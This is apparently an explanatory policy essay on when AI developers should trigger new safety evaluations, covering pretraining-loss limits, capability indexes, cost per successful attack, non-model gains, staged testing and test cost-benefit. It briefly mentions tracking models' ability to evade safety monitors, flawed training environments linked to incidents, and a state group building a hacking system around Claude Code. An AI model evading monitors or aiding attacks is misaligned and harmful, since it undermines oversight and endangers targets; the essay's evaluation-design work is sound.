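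Even honest companies would struggle to compare their models' losses. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

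Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks for training models) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A loss limit could also encourage efficiency gains. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms they weren't allowed to use in full, and that these could leak or give a company a sudden jump once the limit rose. Meanwhile, a company could use these algorithms to make models at the limit cheaper. The best permitted models would then spread faster without exceeding the limit.

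Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would slow development and provide a baseline standard to improve over time. A loss level would be easier to use as a trigger for evaluations than as a limit on the speed of development, because a company that crossed it would only have to run tests and so would have less reason to cheat.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cheaper inference could increase that speedup, because a company that can afford ten times as many research agents may make faster progress with the same model. But it would be hard to separate the agents' contribution from that of human researchers. Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside companies to check the numbers.

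### Capability indexes

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would be unfair to a model that took only the hardest tests, so the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. An online guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it uses item response theory, a method also used to score exams. In a simple version:

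expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with ability. Suppose s is 0.1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 150. A model with an ability of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model tested only on the easy benchmark that scores 88% therefore gets the same index score, 150, as a model tested only on the hard one that scores 50%. This lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks.

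The formula has no term for cost. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index, although Sol cost about 15% as much per task. A rule that required new tests after a five-point rise would not have required any for Sol. A rule with a fixed score, such as "test every model above 150", can still cover a copy trained with less compute, because the copy's score doesn't depend on how much compute its training took.

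Another problem with a five-point rule is that five points might mean a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. The size of a point depends on the assumptions in the model behind the index. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100.

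Scores also depend on who calculates them. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code, and its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. o3's score of 149 on that version therefore doesn't mean that it nearly equals GPT-5, which scored 150 on Epoch's public index. Epoch has recently improved its uncertainty estimates, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. That should help a regulator tell a real difference between two models from noise.

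A general index is most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. It can't replace tests of specific dangers, since two models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in hacking ability, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do. Companies can also raise their scores by training on material similar to the benchmarks, or lower them by leaving out their best results.

### The cost of a successful attack

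McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance across a range of inference budgets instead of a single score. Results at large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do, and results at small budgets show what people with little money could do. They also want evaluators to report how many attempts a model gets and to compare old and new models at the same budgets.

Published hacking scores often can't be compared this way. *CT0* notes that OpenAI has reported the chance that a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 72% on that measure. Without knowing the number of attempts and the cost of each, an outsider can't work out how much an attacker would need to spend.

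With that information, an outsider can divide the cost per attempt by the chance of success to get the average cost of a success. The table shows made-up results for a hacking task, assuming that tokens cost $2 per million and each attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| 10 million | $20 | 16% | $125 |
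| 50 million | $100 | 32% | $313 |

The cheapest way to succeed costs $125 on average. That number falls if the model becomes cheaper, needs fewer tokens or succeeds more often. A regulator could require a new evaluation when it falls to a tenth of its level at the last full evaluation, here $12.50. The tenfold threshold is only an illustration, and no research shows that it is the right one. The cost would fall that far if the model's price dropped to a quarter and its success rate rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, even if a developer thought neither change justified new tests.

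Comparing each model with the last fully evaluated one, not just with its immediate predecessor, would keep small changes from adding up unnoticed. If the price of a given ability fell at the 13-fold average rate that Epoch AI found for general benchmarks, it would trigger a new evaluation about every 11 months.

A developer can often update the cost without running the model again. *Beyond Success Rate* took completed hacking runs and counted a run as a failure if it had cost more than 80 cents before succeeding. One set of expensive runs can show how the model would have done at many smaller budgets. If only the price changes, the evaluator can recalculate the costs at the new price and keep the same success rates.

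The measure works best when a computer can check whether the model succeeded. AISI reported an average cost of $10 a run for its own high-budget tests. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 short hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550. A biology test may need experts to judge the answers, and the fee for using the model might be a tiny part of what a real attack would cost.

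Cost per success also can't be calculated exactly for a model that never succeeds. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at $20 each, its true success rate is probably below 3%, so its cost per success is probably at least $670, but it could be $1,000 or infinite. Evaluators would learn more by measuring how many steps of the task the model completed.

A fixed ratio can also be misleading. A tenfold fall in cost from $100,000 to $10,000 could bring in many new attackers, while one from $2 to 20 cents probably brings in few, because almost anyone could already afford the attack. A developer could therefore set dollar thresholds for different attackers, such as $100 for an amateur and $10,000 for a criminal group, and test again when the cost of an attack first drops below one of them.

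Companies could try to manipulate the measure by choosing tasks their model is bad at or running it on inefficient software. They could also keep a high list price while offering large discounts. An outside evaluator could avoid most of this by choosing the tasks in secret and using the lowest price any customer pays. For an open-weight model, the relevant price is the lowest that any hosting company charges, or the cost of running the model on the attacker's own hardware if that is lower.

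### Gains from outside the model

A model can also become more dangerous when its developer changes neither its parameters nor its price. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three main types of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that don't come from training the base model.

Inference gains come from using more compute when the model runs. One new technique for combining several lines of reasoning let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

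Systems gains come from what people build around a model, such as tools, prompts, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. These systems are often cheap to build, and anyone can copy the method once it is public. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code for a hacking campaign.

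Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data, specialised equipment or unpublished research on pathogens. These gains are the hardest to predict, but only the few people who hold such assets can benefit. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as increasing pretraining compute a thousandfold.

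Efficiency gains matter mainly because they make inference and systems gains more affordable. A team of 100 agents may be too expensive for most attackers this year but affordable next year. Developers can't test every system that people will later build with a model before they release it, so a trigger based only on new models would miss some of the risk.

Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers estimate what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of trying to find the absolute limit of what the model can do. This approach fits well with measuring the cost of an attack. They also suggest watching agent leaderboards, GitHub and social media for new techniques, and reassessing released models when one appears. Forecasting looks most promising for inference gains, because performance often rises fairly predictably with compute.

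They would also spread responsibility beyond the model's developer. A company whose product makes a model much more capable could run its own evaluations, and cloud providers might look for unusual patterns of use. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if other companies took on some of the burden. But they say these measures should supplement developers' tests, and admit that monitoring by cloud providers faces serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles.

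Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what better tools can achieve, so regulators should concentrate on new models. Big Sleep and many other well-known systems did rely on models at or near the frontier. The researchers reply that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the most advanced abilities remain at the frontier. This is a good answer for attacks that many people would like to carry out, but it is less persuasive for abilities so difficult that only the best models have them.

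One advantage of using a new technique as a trigger is that the developer can't control when it appears. But somebody has to notice the technique, and most systems built on frontier models don't make the models meaningfully more dangerous. A developer could first try the technique on a small set of dangerous tasks and test further only if the model did better.

The table compares the possible triggers.

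| Trigger | Catches a cheaply trained copy? | Notices cheaper running? | How early? | Easy to game? | Cost to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pretraining loss | Often, but may miss distilled models | No | Before post-training | Yes, without auditors | Very low |
| Fixed capability score | Usually | No | Before release | Somewhat | Low if the developer already runs the benchmarks |
| Cost per successful attack | If it can carry out the attack | Yes | Before release or a price cut | Somewhat | Thousands of dollars for short hacking tasks, often more for biology |
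| New outside technique | No | Only if it saves compute | After the technique appears | Hard for the developer | Low to watch for, higher to test |

### Testing in stages

A developer could combine these triggers by starting with a notice, running a short check if necessary, and carrying out a full evaluation only if the check found a meaningful change.

The notice would list what had changed since the last full evaluation, including any changes to the model's parameters, price, usage limits, safeguards and the people with access. It would take a few hours to write. If the company had only moved the model to cheaper chips and kept the same price and usage limits, the process could end with the notice.

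For a compressed or distilled copy, the short check would include several hundred harmful requests and a set of dangerous tasks at different budgets. A distilled copy would also need tests in which an agent can choose between safe and harmful actions. For a price cut on an unchanged model, the check might only be a new calculation from old results.

A full evaluation would follow if the copy refused significantly fewer harmful requests, took more harmful actions or completed a dangerous task that the original never had. It would focus on what had changed. If Heron Lite matched Heron at hacking but refused far fewer harmful requests, the company would need to evaluate its safeguards thoroughly but could skip the hacking tests.

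If Heron's price fell by 90%, a successful attack would cost a tenth as much, which would set off the illustrative trigger. But new hacking tests would be useful only if Heron's performance was still improving at the largest budget in the original tests. Otherwise, the company should check whether its monitoring could handle more users and whether the risk was still acceptable.

### When a test is worth its cost

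A test is worth running if:

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the result changes a decision, H is the average harm the changed decision would avoid, and C is the cost of the test, including any delay. A test scores zero if the company would release the model regardless of the result and nobody else would act on it.

Suppose companies release 100 cheaper models, and two of them have a serious fault that a full evaluation would find and the developer would then fix. Each fault would otherwise cause an average of $20 million in harm. A full evaluation costs $1 million. For a randomly chosen model, the expected benefit is 2% × $20 million = $400,000, so the evaluation isn't worth the cost.

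Suppose a short check costs $20,000, catches 90% of the faults and wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of the other models. On average it would produce 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. After an alarm, the chance of a real fault is 1.8 ÷ 6.7, or about 27%. The expected benefit of a full evaluation is then about $5.4 million, well above its cost.

| Approach | Cost of testing | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
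|---|---|---|---|
| No new tests | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full evaluation of every model | $100 million | $40 million | −$60 million |
| Short check, then full evaluation after an alarm | $8.7 million | $36 million | $27.3 million |

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how much harm a fault would cause. About 0.2 faults would remain among the 93.3 models that passed the short check. Fully evaluating those models too would be worthwhile if each fault caused more than about $470 million in harm on average. A 10% chance that a fault causes a $5 billion catastrophe would be enough. For models with abilities that dangerous, passing the short check might not be a good enough reason to skip the full evaluation.

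Companies also have reason to test less than the public would want, because other people suffer most of the harm. If a developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, a full evaluation after an alarm would be worth only $540,000 to it, and it would save money by ignoring the alarm. If a rule left the second stage to the company's discretion, the company could therefore skip the full evaluation even when the short check had correctly raised an alarm.

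Open-weight models need the test before publication, since the developer can't withdraw the parameters afterwards. A later test could still help if it led defenders to act, for example by fixing software that the model can attack.

### False alarms and a shortage of evaluators

A short check with many measures can easily raise too many false alarms. If it has ten independent measures and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a sound model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. In the example, that would mean about 39 false alarms instead of five. The full evaluations they trigger would bring the total cost of testing to $43 million, more than the $36 million of harm avoided.

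It would also take up the time of experts who are hard to replace. If they could carry out 20 full evaluations a year, they could handle seven alarms, but 41 would leave a backlog of 21. They might then rush their work, or companies might get permission to release models without waiting.

The simplest remedy is to repeat any failed measure with new prompts before calling in the experts. If each false alarm had a 5% chance of happening again, the 39 false alarms would fall to about two. The second check would also miss some real faults. If it caught 90% of those the first check found, the number caught would drop from 1.8 to 1.6. Stricter statistical tests are another option, but they need more prompts to catch the same faults.

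Companies may learn to pass a short check without making their models safer, especially if they know the prompts. Evaluators could keep some prompts secret and change them regularly. They could also fully evaluate a few randomly chosen models that passed. In the example, however, five of these evaluations a year would find a missed fault only about once a century, so they would do more to discourage cheating than to measure how well the check works. To measure that, evaluators could weaken a model's refusals or train it to take harmful actions, then mix it in with ordinary models and see whether the short check catches it.
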